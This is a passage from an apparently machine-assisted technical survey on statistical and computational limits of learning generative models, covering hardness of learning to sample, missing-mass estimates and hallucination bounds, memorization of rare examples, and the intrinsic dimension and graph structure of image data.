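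Computing the probability of a given string can be infeasible if k is at least 3, even when the circuit is known. Some bits reveal how certain coins landed, and the others impose conditions such as "coin 4 or coin 9 landed heads". The probability then depends on how many arrangements of the remaining coins meet all the conditions. Counting these arrangements is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. The result relies on the standard assumption that polynomial-size circuits cannot solve all such counting problems.

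Kearns and colleagues also describe a class in which the generator seems to need its whole training set. Each item is a number y together with N, the product of two secret primes. With probability r, y is a square modulo N, and otherwise it is a particular kind of non-square. Under the quadratic residue assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds apart without knowing the primes, so none can learn an evaluator. But a generator can store the training set, pick a y from it at random, and multiply that y by a random square modulo N. The result is a new number of the same kind, so squares appear as often as they did in the training set. Kearns and colleagues conjecture that no efficient algorithm can learn a much more compact generator.

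Two of their other results make different assumptions. If parity functions (which compute whether a selected set of bits contains an odd number of ones) are hard to learn from noisy examples, no efficient algorithm can learn evaluators for the distributions generated by certain simple random automata. If one-way functions (which are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, no efficient algorithm can learn either generators or evaluators for all distributions that small circuits can produce.

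Generating can also be the harder task. Naor, in *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, constructs distributions for which an efficient algorithm can learn an evaluator but not a good generator. According to Tewari, public information is enough to compute the probabilities in this construction, but producing new valid items requires inverting a cryptographic function. The result therefore assumes that nobody can invert the function efficiently without the secret key.

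Kalavasis and colleagues study populations that are uniform over an unknown set, such as all valid programs of a given length. With unlimited computing time, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the candidate sets are. They also construct a class of sets for which efficient algorithms can find a set that fits labelled examples, sample from any known set in the class and count its members exactly, which gives the probability of each item. But no efficient algorithm can learn to sample from an unknown set in the class using examples of its members alone, assuming there is a secure digital signature scheme in which every message has exactly one valid signature.

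One difficulty is that the target set may be tiny. If only one string in a billion is a valid program, a classifier that rejects every string is wrong about only one in a billion, but it is useless for generating programs. However, efficient sampling does not require every kind of efficient learning. Assuming that one-way functions exist, Kalavasis and colleagues describe another class that an efficient algorithm can learn to sample from, but for which no efficient algorithm can learn to predict membership one string at a time with few mistakes.

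Risteski and Vuong (2026), in *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models*, prove that learning to sample is hard for a family of distributions not defined by cryptography. An Ising model is a distribution over many variables, each +1 or −1, whose parameters are the bias of each variable and the strength of the interaction between each pair. Risteski and Vuong construct Ising models that no efficient algorithm can learn to sample from, even if it receives the exact parameters along with the training samples. The parameters determine the distribution completely, so the only obstacle is computing time.

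The construction hides a digital signature scheme inside the model, so that the model's typical outputs encode messages with valid signatures. Checking a signature is easy, but producing one for a new message amounts to forgery. An efficient learner can therefore only repeat messages from its training set, up to a simple transformation, or produce outputs that the true model almost never generates. The same argument rules out efficient amplification for these models. The argument relies on the computational Diffie–Hellman assumption, that in certain groups no efficient algorithm can compute g^(ab) from g, g^a and g^b.

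Efficient algorithms can learn to sample from an Ising model when the largest and smallest eigenvalues of its interaction matrix differ by less than 1. Risteski and Vuong's models, which are hard to learn to sample from, can exceed this limit by an arbitrarily small amount. Algorithms can estimate the parameters efficiently on both sides of the limit.

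## Rare and unseen items in text

Even with unlimited computing time, a learner needs enough examples. A text is a sequence of words from a finite vocabulary, so the number needed follows the same formula as for a die. In the worst case, learning the probabilities of k outcomes to within a summed error of ε takes about k/ε² independent draws.

### Words, pairs and triples

Learning the distribution over a vocabulary of 50,000 words with an error of 0.1 takes 5 million draws. But a language model also has to learn which words occur together. There are 2.5 billion possible pairs of words, which take 2.5 × 10^11 draws, and 125 trillion possible triples, which take 1.25 × 10^16. A corpus of ten trillion words would be long enough for the pairs, but more than a thousand times too short for the triples.

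These figures are too high for real language, partly because they are for the worst case, in which all outcomes are equally likely. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common item has a probability proportional to 1/i. Feldman (2019) notes in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that image and text collections commonly have such long-tailed frequencies. Adding up Canonne's error bound for each outcome gives the smaller figures in the last column below.

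| Outcomes | Number possible | Draws for an error of 0.1, worst case | Draws if the probabilities follow Zipf's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 50,000 | 5 million | 1.7 million |
| Pairs | 2.5 × 10^9 | 2.5 × 10^11 | 4.5 × 10^10 |
| Triples | 1.25 × 10^14 | 1.25 × 10^16 | 1.5 × 10^15 |

Most combinations of words, such as "the of", also never occur. An impossible pair adds no error because its count is always zero, even if the learner doesn't know in advance that the pair is impossible. If only 1% of pairs can occur, the worst case falls from 250 billion draws to 2.5 billion. Language models also don't learn each combination separately, since examples of "on Tuesday morning" help with "on Wednesday morning".

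A long tail of rare items makes it harder to see every item. Under Zipf's law with 50,000 items, about 17% of 50,000 draws produce an item that appears only once in the sample. If the 2.5 billion ordered pairs of these items followed the same law, the share would still be about 16% after a billion draws.

### Estimating the probability of unseen items

The missing mass of a training set is the total probability, under the population distribution, of all items absent from the set. If a program only replays its training examples, the total variation distance between its output distribution and the population distribution is at least the missing mass.

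The total probability of the items missing from a training set, called the missing mass, can be estimated by the share of the set's n examples that appear exactly once. I. J. Good published this method, now called the Good–Turing estimate, in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If we remove one example at random from the training set, that example is a draw from the same distribution and independent of the other n − 1, so the chance that it is missing from them is their expected missing mass. It is missing from them exactly when it appeared only once in the full set.

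In n draws, an item with probability p appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Summing over all items and dividing by n gives the expected share of once-seen examples, Σp(1 − p)^(n−1). The expected missing mass is Σp(1 − p)^n. The first sum is larger by Σp²(1 − p)^(n−1), which is 1/n times the expected total probability of the once-seen items and therefore at most 1/n.

A single training set can deviate from these averages. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, combine earlier results into a bound on the deviation. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the missing mass by at most

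1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/n).

For a million examples and 95% confidence, ln(4/γ) is 4.38 and the bound is 0.0051, about half a percentage point. So if 300,000 of a million sentences appear only once, the missing mass is between 29.5% and 30.5%.

The bound holds for every distribution, even one with infinitely many outcomes, for which no sample size guarantees an accurate estimate of the whole distribution. It is easier to satisfy because it concerns a single number, the total probability of the missing items. The estimate does not identify those items or show how the probability is divided among them.

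The bound also assumes independent draws, but web pages are not independent. If other sites copy a sentence that someone wrote once, the sentence no longer counts as seen once, and the estimate is too low. Deleting repeated passages from the corpus may make the estimate too high.

### How unseen facts lead to false statements

A model that matches the population has to give the missing mass to items it has never seen. For grammatical sentences this can work, because grammar has patterns. It is harder for facts without a pattern, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that under certain conditions a model must then produce false statements at about the rate of the missing mass. False but plausible statements by language models are commonly called hallucinations. The theorem has five premises:

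- The statements are arbitrary, so knowing some of them does not help to work out others. This excludes arithmetic, which follows rules.
- The training set consists of independent draws from a population that contains only true statements, with at most one in each document.
- False statements vastly outnumber true ones. For each lunch that someone ate, there are many that they could have eaten but did not.
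- Given the training set, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability. Kalai and Vempala call this regularity.
- The model is calibrated, or nearly so.

Calibration here means that the model's probabilities are right on average. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.001 to each of 200 statements. It is calibrated on these if their average probability in the population is also 0.001, even if half have a probability of 0.002 and the other half are false, with a probability of 0. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between the model distribution and the population distribution after averaging the latter over each group of statements to which the model gives the same probability.

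All the statements to which a calibrated model assigns a given probability have the same total probability under the model as under the population. Probability can therefore move from unseen statements to seen ones only through averaging in groups that contain both, and the premises ensure that this amount is tiny because unseen statements are so much more numerous. The model thus gives unseen statements a total probability close to the missing mass. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, so almost all of this probability goes to false statements.

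The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of false statements among the model's outputs is at least

(share of once-seen facts) − (miscalibration) − 3r/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n),

where r is the largest possible ratio of true to false statements. Suppose that 30% of a million training facts appear once, there are 100,000 false statements for each true one, and the model is perfectly calibrated. For 99% confidence the last two terms are 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points, so at least 29.1% of the model's statements are false.

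The bound can't be made much better under these premises. Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated algorithm that usually prints a random training fact but, with probability equal to the share of facts seen only once, prints a random unseen statement instead. It therefore makes false statements at most that often. It is a poor language model because it gives all seen facts the same probability.

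The regularity assumption is the least realistic. Someone who has had the same lunch every day for a year will probably have it tomorrow, and a model can learn this. Kalai and Vempala accept that such patterns could reduce the number of false statements. The theorem also does not explain why models invent references to books and articles, because a published work usually appears in several places, such as an author's home page and library indexes. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause.

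### Questions and the answer "I don't know"

Unlike Kalai and Vempala, Kalai and colleagues study models that receive questions and can answer "I don't know". In their setting, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list of possible answers. Each time a question appears in the population, the correct answer follows with a probability that depends on the question, and otherwise "I don't know" follows. The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training set, divided by the training set's size N.

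With probability at least 99%, the model's error rate is at least

(singleton rate) − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − (calibration gap),

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, E is 364. Suppose the singleton rate is 20% and the calibration gap is zero. With a billion examples, the bound is 18.9%. With a million, it is only 7.7%, because the sampling term alone takes away 11.8 points. Kalai and colleagues also give an efficient and perfectly calibrated algorithm with an error rate of at most 21.2% for a million examples and 20.0% for a billion.

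The training set contains no information about the answers to questions it never answers, so in the proof we can treat these answers as if they were drawn at random after training. Each possible answer is then equally likely to be correct, whatever probabilities the model has given them.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem, since a calibrated model gives this reply only as often as it occurs in the population. Obituary writers know the date of birth, so they state it without doubt, even for a person who is not in the model's training data.

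Ordinary training also pushes models towards calibration. Kalai and colleagues consider how the average log-loss changes if we multiply the probabilities of all responses above a certain threshold by a common factor and rescale the total to 1. The slope of the loss at a factor of 1 has the same magnitude as the calibration gap. If the gap is not zero and the network can represent such a rescaling, some small change in the factor reduces the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training and less so after reinforcement learning, which agrees with this argument.

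Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in models small enough to control. They trained simple models on lists of film facts, such as an actor, a director and a year, to predict each item from the one before. When they raised the share of facts seen only once from 0% to 100%, the share of false outputs rose from about 0% to about 50%. In a perfectly calibrated model it would rise twice as steeply, but these models also became more miscalibrated, and the bound subtracts miscalibration. The share of false outputs also rose with the share of once-seen facts when they fine-tuned four small language models, versions of T5 and GPT-2, on fictional biographies.

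### What it costs to avoid false statements

A model could avoid errors by declining to give uncertain answers. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, so the lower bound cannot apply to it, and it is in fact badly calibrated. For a model meant to copy the population distribution, the penalty for declining depends on how we measure the error.

Suppose that the missing mass is 30%, that there are 100,000 false statements for each true one, and that the unseen true statements are equally probable. Suppose also that the model gives the seen statements the right probabilities relative to one another and gives every unseen statement the same probability.

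| Where the model puts the 30% | False statements | Total variation distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on unseen statements (calibrated) | 30% | 0.3 | 3.45 |
| 1 point on unseen statements, 29 on seen ones | 1% | 0.3 | 4.23 |
| 1 point on unseen statements, 29 on "I don't know" | 1% | 0.3 | 4.47 |
| All on "I don't know" | 0% | 0.3 | Infinite |

The total variation distance is the same in every row, because each model gives the unseen true statements almost none of the probability they should have. Declining is therefore no worse than guessing by this measure. KL divergence, which pretraining minimizes, is much lower for a model that guesses, because a model that gives every unseen statement zero probability has infinite loss in the 30% of cases where a new one comes up.

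A model that declines to answer questions also withholds some correct answers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked four leading 2025 models the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test. They then had each model answer every question twice and withhold its answer if the two replies were inconsistent.

| Model | Correct, answering normally | Correct, with the check | Wrong, answering normally | Wrong, with the check |
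|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones for every model, but it lowered the percentage of correct answers, the usual headline score. Nearly all of the ten influential tests the paper reviewed gave "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so developers who choose models by such scores favour the ones that guess. When the questions included the credit for abstaining, the check improved every model's score.

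A second objection is that a model can look facts up. Kalai and Vempala note that even a database built only from the training data can help, because a network may fail to reproduce facts it has seen. Such a database does not contain the unseen facts, though. A web search may find them, and the lower bound then does not apply, because it covers only learners limited to the training set. The search in effect enlarges the training set, so the missing mass shrinks to the probability of the facts that neither source contains.

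A lookup system can also avoid errors completely. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. As a copy of the population, it can only replay stored answers and do calculations, so it leaves out all the other sentences that people write.

The remaining objection is that a model need not be calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid false statements. In their terms, a model innovates if it gives positive probability to any statement outside its training set. A model that produces false statements must innovate, because the training set contains only true ones. Conversely, a model that innovates gives positive probability to at least one unseen statement. By the regularity premise, this statement is as likely to be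 true as any other unseen one. If the population contains at most K true statements and there are |U| unseen ones, that chance is at most K/|U|. So with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, the statement is false and the model can produce it.

Das and Srivastava also show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of false outputs is at least the share of unseen outputs times 1 − K/(δ|U|). If K/|U| is one in 100,000 and 30% of a model's outputs are unseen statements, then with probability at least 99%, at least 29.97% of its outputs are false. Within this framework, a model can avoid false statements completely only by repeating the training set. A badly calibrated model can produce fewer false statements than a calibrated one, but only by producing fewer new statements.

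One experiment used simple models that predict each word from up to six earlier ones, trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. People and four language models judged whether the generated texts could be reviews, and the share that failed closely followed the share that was new. The test mainly measured whether the text made sense, so it provides little evidence about false statements of fact.

To make models less calibrated, Miao and Kearns repeated some of the training examples. In one run with the T5-Small model, about 28% of the facts appeared once. Towards the end of training, they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times, and the share of false statements fell by about 40%. The model's error rate on direct questions stopped falling, while that of a model trained without the repeats continued to fall. In the GPT-2 models, repeating examples at the end of training increased false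 statements, while repeating them at the start reduced false statements by 8–10%. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may state the repeated facts too often, which is also an error in copying the population.

### Why a single example can be worth memorizing

Feldman argues that a learner with long-tailed data should not ignore facts it has seen only once, even though any one of them may be an oddity that will never come up again. The argument is about classifiers, which assign a label to each item. A classifier memorizes an item's label if it gets the label right when the item is in the training set, but probably would not if the item were removed.

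Suppose a learner cannot work out an item's label from other items. If an item appeared once among n examples, its probability could be around 1/n or far lower, and the learner cannot tell which from the data. Memorizing the label of a very rare item does no harm, but ignoring an item with a probability near 1/n adds about 1/n to the error rate. The learner should therefore memorize the label in both cases.

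Feldman proved that a learner's expected error exceeds the best possible learner's by at least τ times the expected number of once-seen items it mislabels, where τ is the average probability of an item that appeared exactly once. For Zipf's law with 50,000 items and n = 50,000 examples, Feldman calculates that τ is about 0.47/n, although the rarest item has a probability of only 0.09/n.

With ten equally common labels, the best learner in this example has an error rate of about 15%, because 17% of the probability lies on unseen items and a guessed label is wrong nine times in ten. Also guessing the labels of items seen once raises the error rate by about 7 percentage points (0.47 × 17% × 0.9).

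The same numbers apply to a model that copies a distribution. Counting gives each once-seen item a probability of 1/n, about twice its average true probability in this example. A model that never generates these items loses about 8% of the population's probability, while one that generates them as often as they appear in the sample gives them 17%.

The theorem also covers wrong labels. If nothing else in the data indicates the label of an item seen only once, the recorded label is still the best guess, so the learner has to memorize some mistakes. Two photographs are almost never identical, so Feldman extends the result to groups of similar items, such as pictures of one bird species from a certain angle. This extension assumes that learning one example of a group improves predictions for the others.

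Results on private training fit the argument. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can influence a model, which prevents a classifier from memorizing individual labels. Feldman cites classifiers trained this way that reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits and 82.7% on photographed house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models trained without privacy. But private training also adds noise to what the model learns from common items, so not all of the difference in accuracy comes from the long tail.

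*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) uses similar populations to study learners that must store more than labels. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a later theorem of this kind shows that the information an accurate learner must store about examples it has seen only once can grow in proportion to their number and dimension. Some accurate classifiers must therefore store details of their training data that are useless for labelling.

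### Once-seen examples and new discoveries

Unseen statements include undiscovered truths as well as falsehoods. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the regularity premise with the more realistic assumption that some unseen statements are plausible candidates, each true with a probability between α and β, while the rest are almost certainly false. A model should then produce between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) true candidates for every false one. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, that is one discovery for every false candidate.

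To test whether once-seen examples lead to discoveries, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it. In one task, the models proposed the chemical formula of a material with given properties. The training materials came from a November 2024 copy of a public database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 copy. The researchers kept the training sets the same size but varied the share of materials whose combination of elements appeared only once, from 0% to 100%. The models recovered more of the new formulas as this share rose. The same happened in a second task, where the models proposed changes to DNA sequences.

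In tests of gpt-oss-20b on held-out materials from the 2024 database, both correct and incorrect new formulas became more common as the share of combinations seen only once rose.

A training set with more combinations that appear only once is normally also more varied, and that variety could explain the gains. To check this, the researchers used 5,000 distinct combinations in every set of 10,000 examples and changed only how evenly the examples were spread over them. The models still found more new formulas when more combinations appeared only once.

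These results are related to Feldman's argument but don't test it directly, because the experiment changed the make-up of the training set and did not measure whether the models memorized particular examples. In the final stage of training, going through the reasoning examples three or five times instead of once led the models to make more discoveries when few combinations appeared only once in the data, but fewer when most did.

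## Structure in data that lowers the sample requirement

Smoothness alone does not make high-dimensional distributions learnable from a practical number of samples, so image models must benefit from some further structure in photographs. Theorists have considered three possibilities, each of which lowers the sample requirement in theory: the data vary in only a few directions, each recorded value depends directly on only a few others, or the distributions hardest to learn are too improbable to matter. Photographs fit the first two only roughly, and nobody has measured whether they fit the third.

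### Data that vary in few directions

Suppose a fixed camera photographs a clock with a single hand. Each picture may contain a million values, but the position of the hand determines all of them, so the pictures lie along a curve in a million-dimensional space. The intrinsic dimension of the data is the number of directions in which they vary, here 1. If the brightness of the room also changes, the pictures lie on a surface with an intrinsic dimension of 2. Below, "surface" means a set of this kind with any number of dimensions.

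Tang and Yang worked out how fast an estimator can learn a distribution on an unknown surface. Let d be the intrinsic dimension, t the smoothness of the density along the surface, b the smoothness of the surface itself, and s the smoothness of the tests that measure the error, which is 1 for the Wasserstein distance. Up to logarithmic factors, the best worst-case error falls at the slowest of these three rates:

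n^(−1/2), n^(−(s+t)/(2t+d)) and n^(−sb/d).

The first two are the rates for an ordinary density in d dimensions, so they would apply even if the statistician knew the surface. The last comes from having to locate the surface. The number of values recorded per observation does not appear in any exponent. The theorem requires a surface without edges, a density that stays above some positive level everywhere on it, t no greater than b − 1, and noise-free observations.

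### Estimates for photographs

The intrinsic dimension of a real dataset can be estimated from the distances between its items. If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the radius of a neighbourhood doubles the number of points in it. On a flat sheet the number quadruples, and in m dimensions it grows by a factor of 2^m. For an item x, let T_j be the distance to its j-th nearest neighbour. The estimate of m at x is the reciprocal of the average of ln(T_k/T_j) over j from 1 to k − 1.

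In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied this method to standard image collections and combined the estimates for individual images by averaging their reciprocals. Each picture in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 150,528 values at the size they used.

| Collection | 3 neighbours | 5 neighbours | 10 neighbours | 20 neighbours |
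|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| CelebA (faces) | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

An intrinsic dimension estimate of 43 with ten neighbours means that an image's nine nearest neighbours are, on average, only about 2.3% closer to it than the tenth. The method assumes that the density is constant across this neighbourhood, which is doubtful for photographs because even the nearest neighbour may be far away in high dimensions.

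To check their method of estimating intrinsic dimension, Pope and colleagues applied it to images from a GAN with 128 random inputs. They fixed all but ten inputs, so the images' intrinsic dimension could not exceed ten, and the estimates settled around ten. This is good evidence that the method works when images lie on a low-dimensional surface, but it doesn't show that photographs lie on one.

They also trained classifiers on generated pictures of two dog breeds. When more of the generator's inputs varied, the classifiers needed more training examples to reach the same error, while enlarging the pictures made almost no difference. Real image collections with higher intrinsic dimension also mostly needed more examples, with some exceptions for small training sets. Telling two breeds apart is easier than learning the distribution of their pictures, so the experiment supports the role of intrinsic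 dimension only indirectly.

*Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning* (Goyal and Póczos, 2026) gives a lower figure for ImageNet, 19, taken from *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (2018). The 2018 paper measured the intrinsic dimension of the feature vectors that a trained network computes from images. A network that recognizes objects discards much of what distinguishes one picture from another, so the figure is probably too low for the pictures themselves.

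Even 19 dimensions are too many for smoothness alone. The table below assumes two derivatives for the density and three for the surface.

| Intrinsic dimension | Extra data for a tenfold smaller total variation distance, surface known | Extra data for a tenfold smaller Wasserstein distance, surface unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 3 × 10^11 times | 5 × 10^7 times |
| 26 | 10^15 times | 10^10 times |
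| 43 | 3 × 10^23 times | 5 × 10^15 times |
| 150,528 (no reduction) | 10^75,266 times | 10^50,177 times |

For 19 dimensions the total variation rate is n^(−2/23). Goyal and Póczos calculate that reaching n^(−1/4) would take a smoothness of 9.5, and the same formula gives 21.5 for 43 dimensions. Low intrinsic dimension thus removes most of the curse of dimensionality, but the rate is still far too slow to explain how image models learn.

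### The cost of an unknown surface

The total variation figures in the table assume that the statistician knows the surface. If the surface is unknown, Tang and Yang's theorem gives a total variation rate of n^0, meaning that no estimator's worst-case error goes to zero.

To see why, suppose the data lie on a curve above the interval from 0 to 1. As in Devroye's construction, divide the interval into M cells of equal probability and toss a fair coin for each, this time to decide whether the curve has a tiny bump up or down. In a cell without observations, the estimator has to guess. The two possible curves share no points, so a wrong guess puts all of that cell's probability in the wrong place. After n observations, the expected total variation distance is therefore at least ½(1 − 1/M)^n. With a million observations and 100 million cells, this bound is 0.495.

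A shallow ripple in a density causes only a small error, but making the bumps in a curve shallower does not reduce the total variation error at all, because the curve still misses the true one, however close it is. Tang and Yang link this to the unstable training of the original GANs. If the generator's images and the real ones lie on surfaces that are not aligned, a discriminator can tell them apart perfectly even when the surfaces are very close, and its scores then give the generator little useful guidance.

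When the surface is divided into about n cells, a fixed share of them contain no samples. In d dimensions, these cells are about n^(−1/d) wide, and a surface with smoothness b can have bumps of height n^(−b/d) in them. In Wasserstein distance, a wrong guess about a bump adds an error of only about the bump's height, so the error from locating the surface is about n^(−b/d) when s = 1.

Some kernel methods avoid this difficulty by estimating the density only at points already known to lie on the surface. Their error depends on d, not on the number of recorded values. As Tang and Yang point out, these methods cannot generate new items because they do not locate the surface.

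Noise makes the surface much harder to find. If each observation is a point on the surface plus normal noise of a fixed size in all directions, the error in locating the surface from n observations cannot fall faster than about 1/ln n, according to a result that Tang and Yang cite. At that rate, halving the error requires squaring the sample size. Photographs contain sensor noise, but an image generator may reproduce it along with the picture, so it may not need to find the noise-free surface.

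### Several surfaces

The requirement that the density stay above a positive level everywhere rules out data in separate clusters, since the density between clusters is close to zero. Wu and Cai (2026) write in *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions* that many earlier theorems about diffusion models on low-dimensional data had similar restrictions, and that most covered only a single surface.

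Wu and Cai instead assume that the data lie on a finite number of flat subspaces through the origin, each with at most k dimensions. Every subspace must hold a reasonable share of the probability, the intersections must have zero probability, and very distant points must be rare within each subspace. The density within a subspace can have any shape, including gaps and spikes. They prove that a diffusion sampler can get within ε of the population in Wasserstein distance using about ε^(−k) examples, up to logarithmic factors, or ε^(−2) if k is 1.

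A diffusion model generates images by following the score, the gradient of the log density of noise-blurred data. For data on one k-dimensional subspace, the score at a noisy point x is the sum of two parts. One part points straight back to the subspace and equals −(x − x₀)/v, where x₀ is the nearest point on the subspace and v is the noise variance. The other part lies along the subspace and is the score of a k-dimensional distribution. With several subspaces, the score is an average of these sums, each weighted by the probability that the noisy point came from that subspace. Once the subspaces are known, the learner only has to estimate k-dimensional scores.

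The guarantee covers a method built for the proof, which estimates the score with kernels. Wu and Cai describe this method as a theoretical device, not a substitute for a neural network. Flat subspaces are also much easier to find than curved surfaces, because without noise, k points in general position exactly determine a k-dimensional subspace through the origin.

A program that replays its training set attains the same rate on k-dimensional data. For k = 19, a tenfold improvement takes 10^19 times as many examples. The theorem shows that separate clusters don't worsen a diffusion sampler's rate, but it doesn't explain why such a sampler would produce good new pictures.

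### Images without a fixed dimension

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, found that photographs do not lie near a single surface of fixed dimension. They trained a network on 64×64-pixel ImageNet images to compute the log density of an image, then examined the learned density around individual images.

If the data form two separate clusters, learning the density from its gradient alone gives each cluster's shape but not how much probability it has relative to the other. Adding noise eventually merges the clusters, so the researchers trained the network on noisy images to match how the log density changes with both the image and the amount of noise. Together, these two slopes determine the clusters' relative probabilities. At very high noise the distribution is almost exactly normal, which fixes the remaining constant in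 the log density.

The number of directions in which the density extended around an image depended on the image and on the size of the neighbourhood. Some images had fairly large full-dimensional neighbourhoods, so a small change in any direction gave another plausible image. Others had low-dimensional neighbourhoods even at scales finer than the rounding of pixel values. Log density also varied widely across images, and was low for dense textures and high for sparse pictures.

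These are properties of the network's estimate, and no one can check them against the true density. But two networks trained on separate parts of the data assigned almost the same density to each image, so the variation is unlikely to come from chance features of one training set. A bias shared by both networks could still affect it.

An average such as 43 hides this variation, and the rate depends on the hardest region. Suppose that 90% of images lie in ten-dimensional regions and 10% in 40-dimensional ones, that the density on each region has two derivatives, and that all constants equal one. The ten-dimensional images cause most of the total variation error until the sample reaches about 2.5 billion examples. Beyond that, the 40-dimensional images cause most of it, and the error falls almost as slowly as if every image were 40-dimensional.

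### Values that depend directly on few others

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, which is one reason why images might lie near a low-dimensional surface. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) cites a finding that 3-by-3 patches of photographs concentrate around a two-dimensional surface. But the dimensions of independent parts add up, so a picture made of 100 unrelated patches with two dimensions each would have an intrinsic dimension of 200, and a larger picture would have more. The paper therefore suggests treating an image as a Markov random field, in which nearby pixels depend on each other directly and distant ones only through the pixels between them.

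A graph can describe such a pattern, with a dot for each variable and a line between any two that depend on each other directly. If a set of dots separates two parts of the graph, the variables in those parts are independent once we know the values at the separating dots. For example, daily temperatures might form a chain, in which tomorrow's temperature depends on those of earlier days only through today's.

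*Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation* (Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam, 2024) introduced a measure of such graphs called resilience. The resilience r is the smallest number of rounds needed to clear the graph when each round removes one dot from every connected piece. A chain of seven dots has a resilience of 3. The first round removes the middle dot, the second removes the middle dot of each remaining piece of three, and the third removes the four isolated dots.

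They prove that for densities with a known limit on their slope, the summed error falls as n^(−1/(r+2)), up to a logarithmic factor. This is Stone's rate for one derivative, with r in place of the number of variables. Removing a dot corresponds to fixing that variable's value, which makes the remaining pieces independent, so a learner can study them separately. Each variable has to be learned only in combination with the variables removed earlier from the piece that contained it, and there are at most r − 1 of these.

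| Graph | Resilience | Extra data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| One central variable connected to all the others, any number of variables | 2 | 16 times |
| Chain of 1,023 variables | At most 10 | At most 4,096 times |
| Grid of 31 by 31 pixels | At most 83 | At most 4 × 10^25 times |
| 961 variables, each connected to every other | 961 | About 10^290 times |

The figure of 83 for the grid comes from removing the middle column dot by dot, then the middle row of each half, and so on. In general, the resilience of a square grid grows no faster than about the square root of the number of pixels. This is a huge reduction, but no training set could be large enough to make the resulting guarantee useful for pictures.

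The same guarantee holds if the learner knows only a bound on the graph's resilience, not the graph itself. But the sample requirement also contains a factor of about r·d^(r/2+1), where d is now the number of variables. For the chain of 1,023 variables and a summed error of 0.1, the formula gives about 10^31 examples, before multiplying by a further factor for the slope.

Better rates exist for trees, which are graphs without loops, such as chains. Vandermeulen and colleagues cite a rate of n^(−1/4) from Györfi, Kontorovich and Weiss, which holds for any number of variables but with a constant that may depend on the density. This is Stone's exponent for one derivative and two variables. Two variables are enough because the distributions of neighbouring pairs completely determine the density of a tree. If the learner knows the tree and a limit on the slope, the errors from the pairs at most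 add up, so the total error is at most of order d·n^(−1/4) for every density in the class. With constants set to one, the chain needs 10^16 examples instead of 10^31. The rate based on resilience covers all graphs, but it overstates the number of examples needed for chains.

To test the assumption on photographs, Vandermeulen and colleagues measured the correlation between one pixel and all the others in CIFAR-10. The pixel was correlated with many others across the picture. Once they controlled for the pixels around it, its correlation with more distant ones largely disappeared, and they concluded that a grid is a valid model of images.

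This test is weak because two variables can have zero correlation and still depend on each other. The exact assumption also fails in obvious cases, such as portraits. Under the grid model, once a ring of skin around the left eye is known, the right eye would give no further information about what is inside the ring. In reality, the right eye reveals the colour of the left. A realistic graph would need some long connections, and these can raise the resilience.

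### Average difficulty instead of worst-case difficulty

The limits so far concern the hardest distribution in a class, and averaging over the class does not help if every pattern of ripples is equally likely. Goyal and Póczos argue that some distributions are more plausible than others as descriptions of real populations. In their example, the distribution of all dog pictures is a plausible target, and so is the distribution for a particular breed, but the distribution of dog pictures with one particular pixel blacked out is hardly worth considering.

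They suppose that the population distribution is itself a random draw from a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible populations. An estimator's Bayes risk is its error averaged over both the prior and the training sets. A prior is sparse with dimension k if there is a constant c such that, for every collection A of distributions and every share ε between 0 and 1, some part B of A satisfies two conditions:

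- B has at least the share ε of A's probability under the prior.
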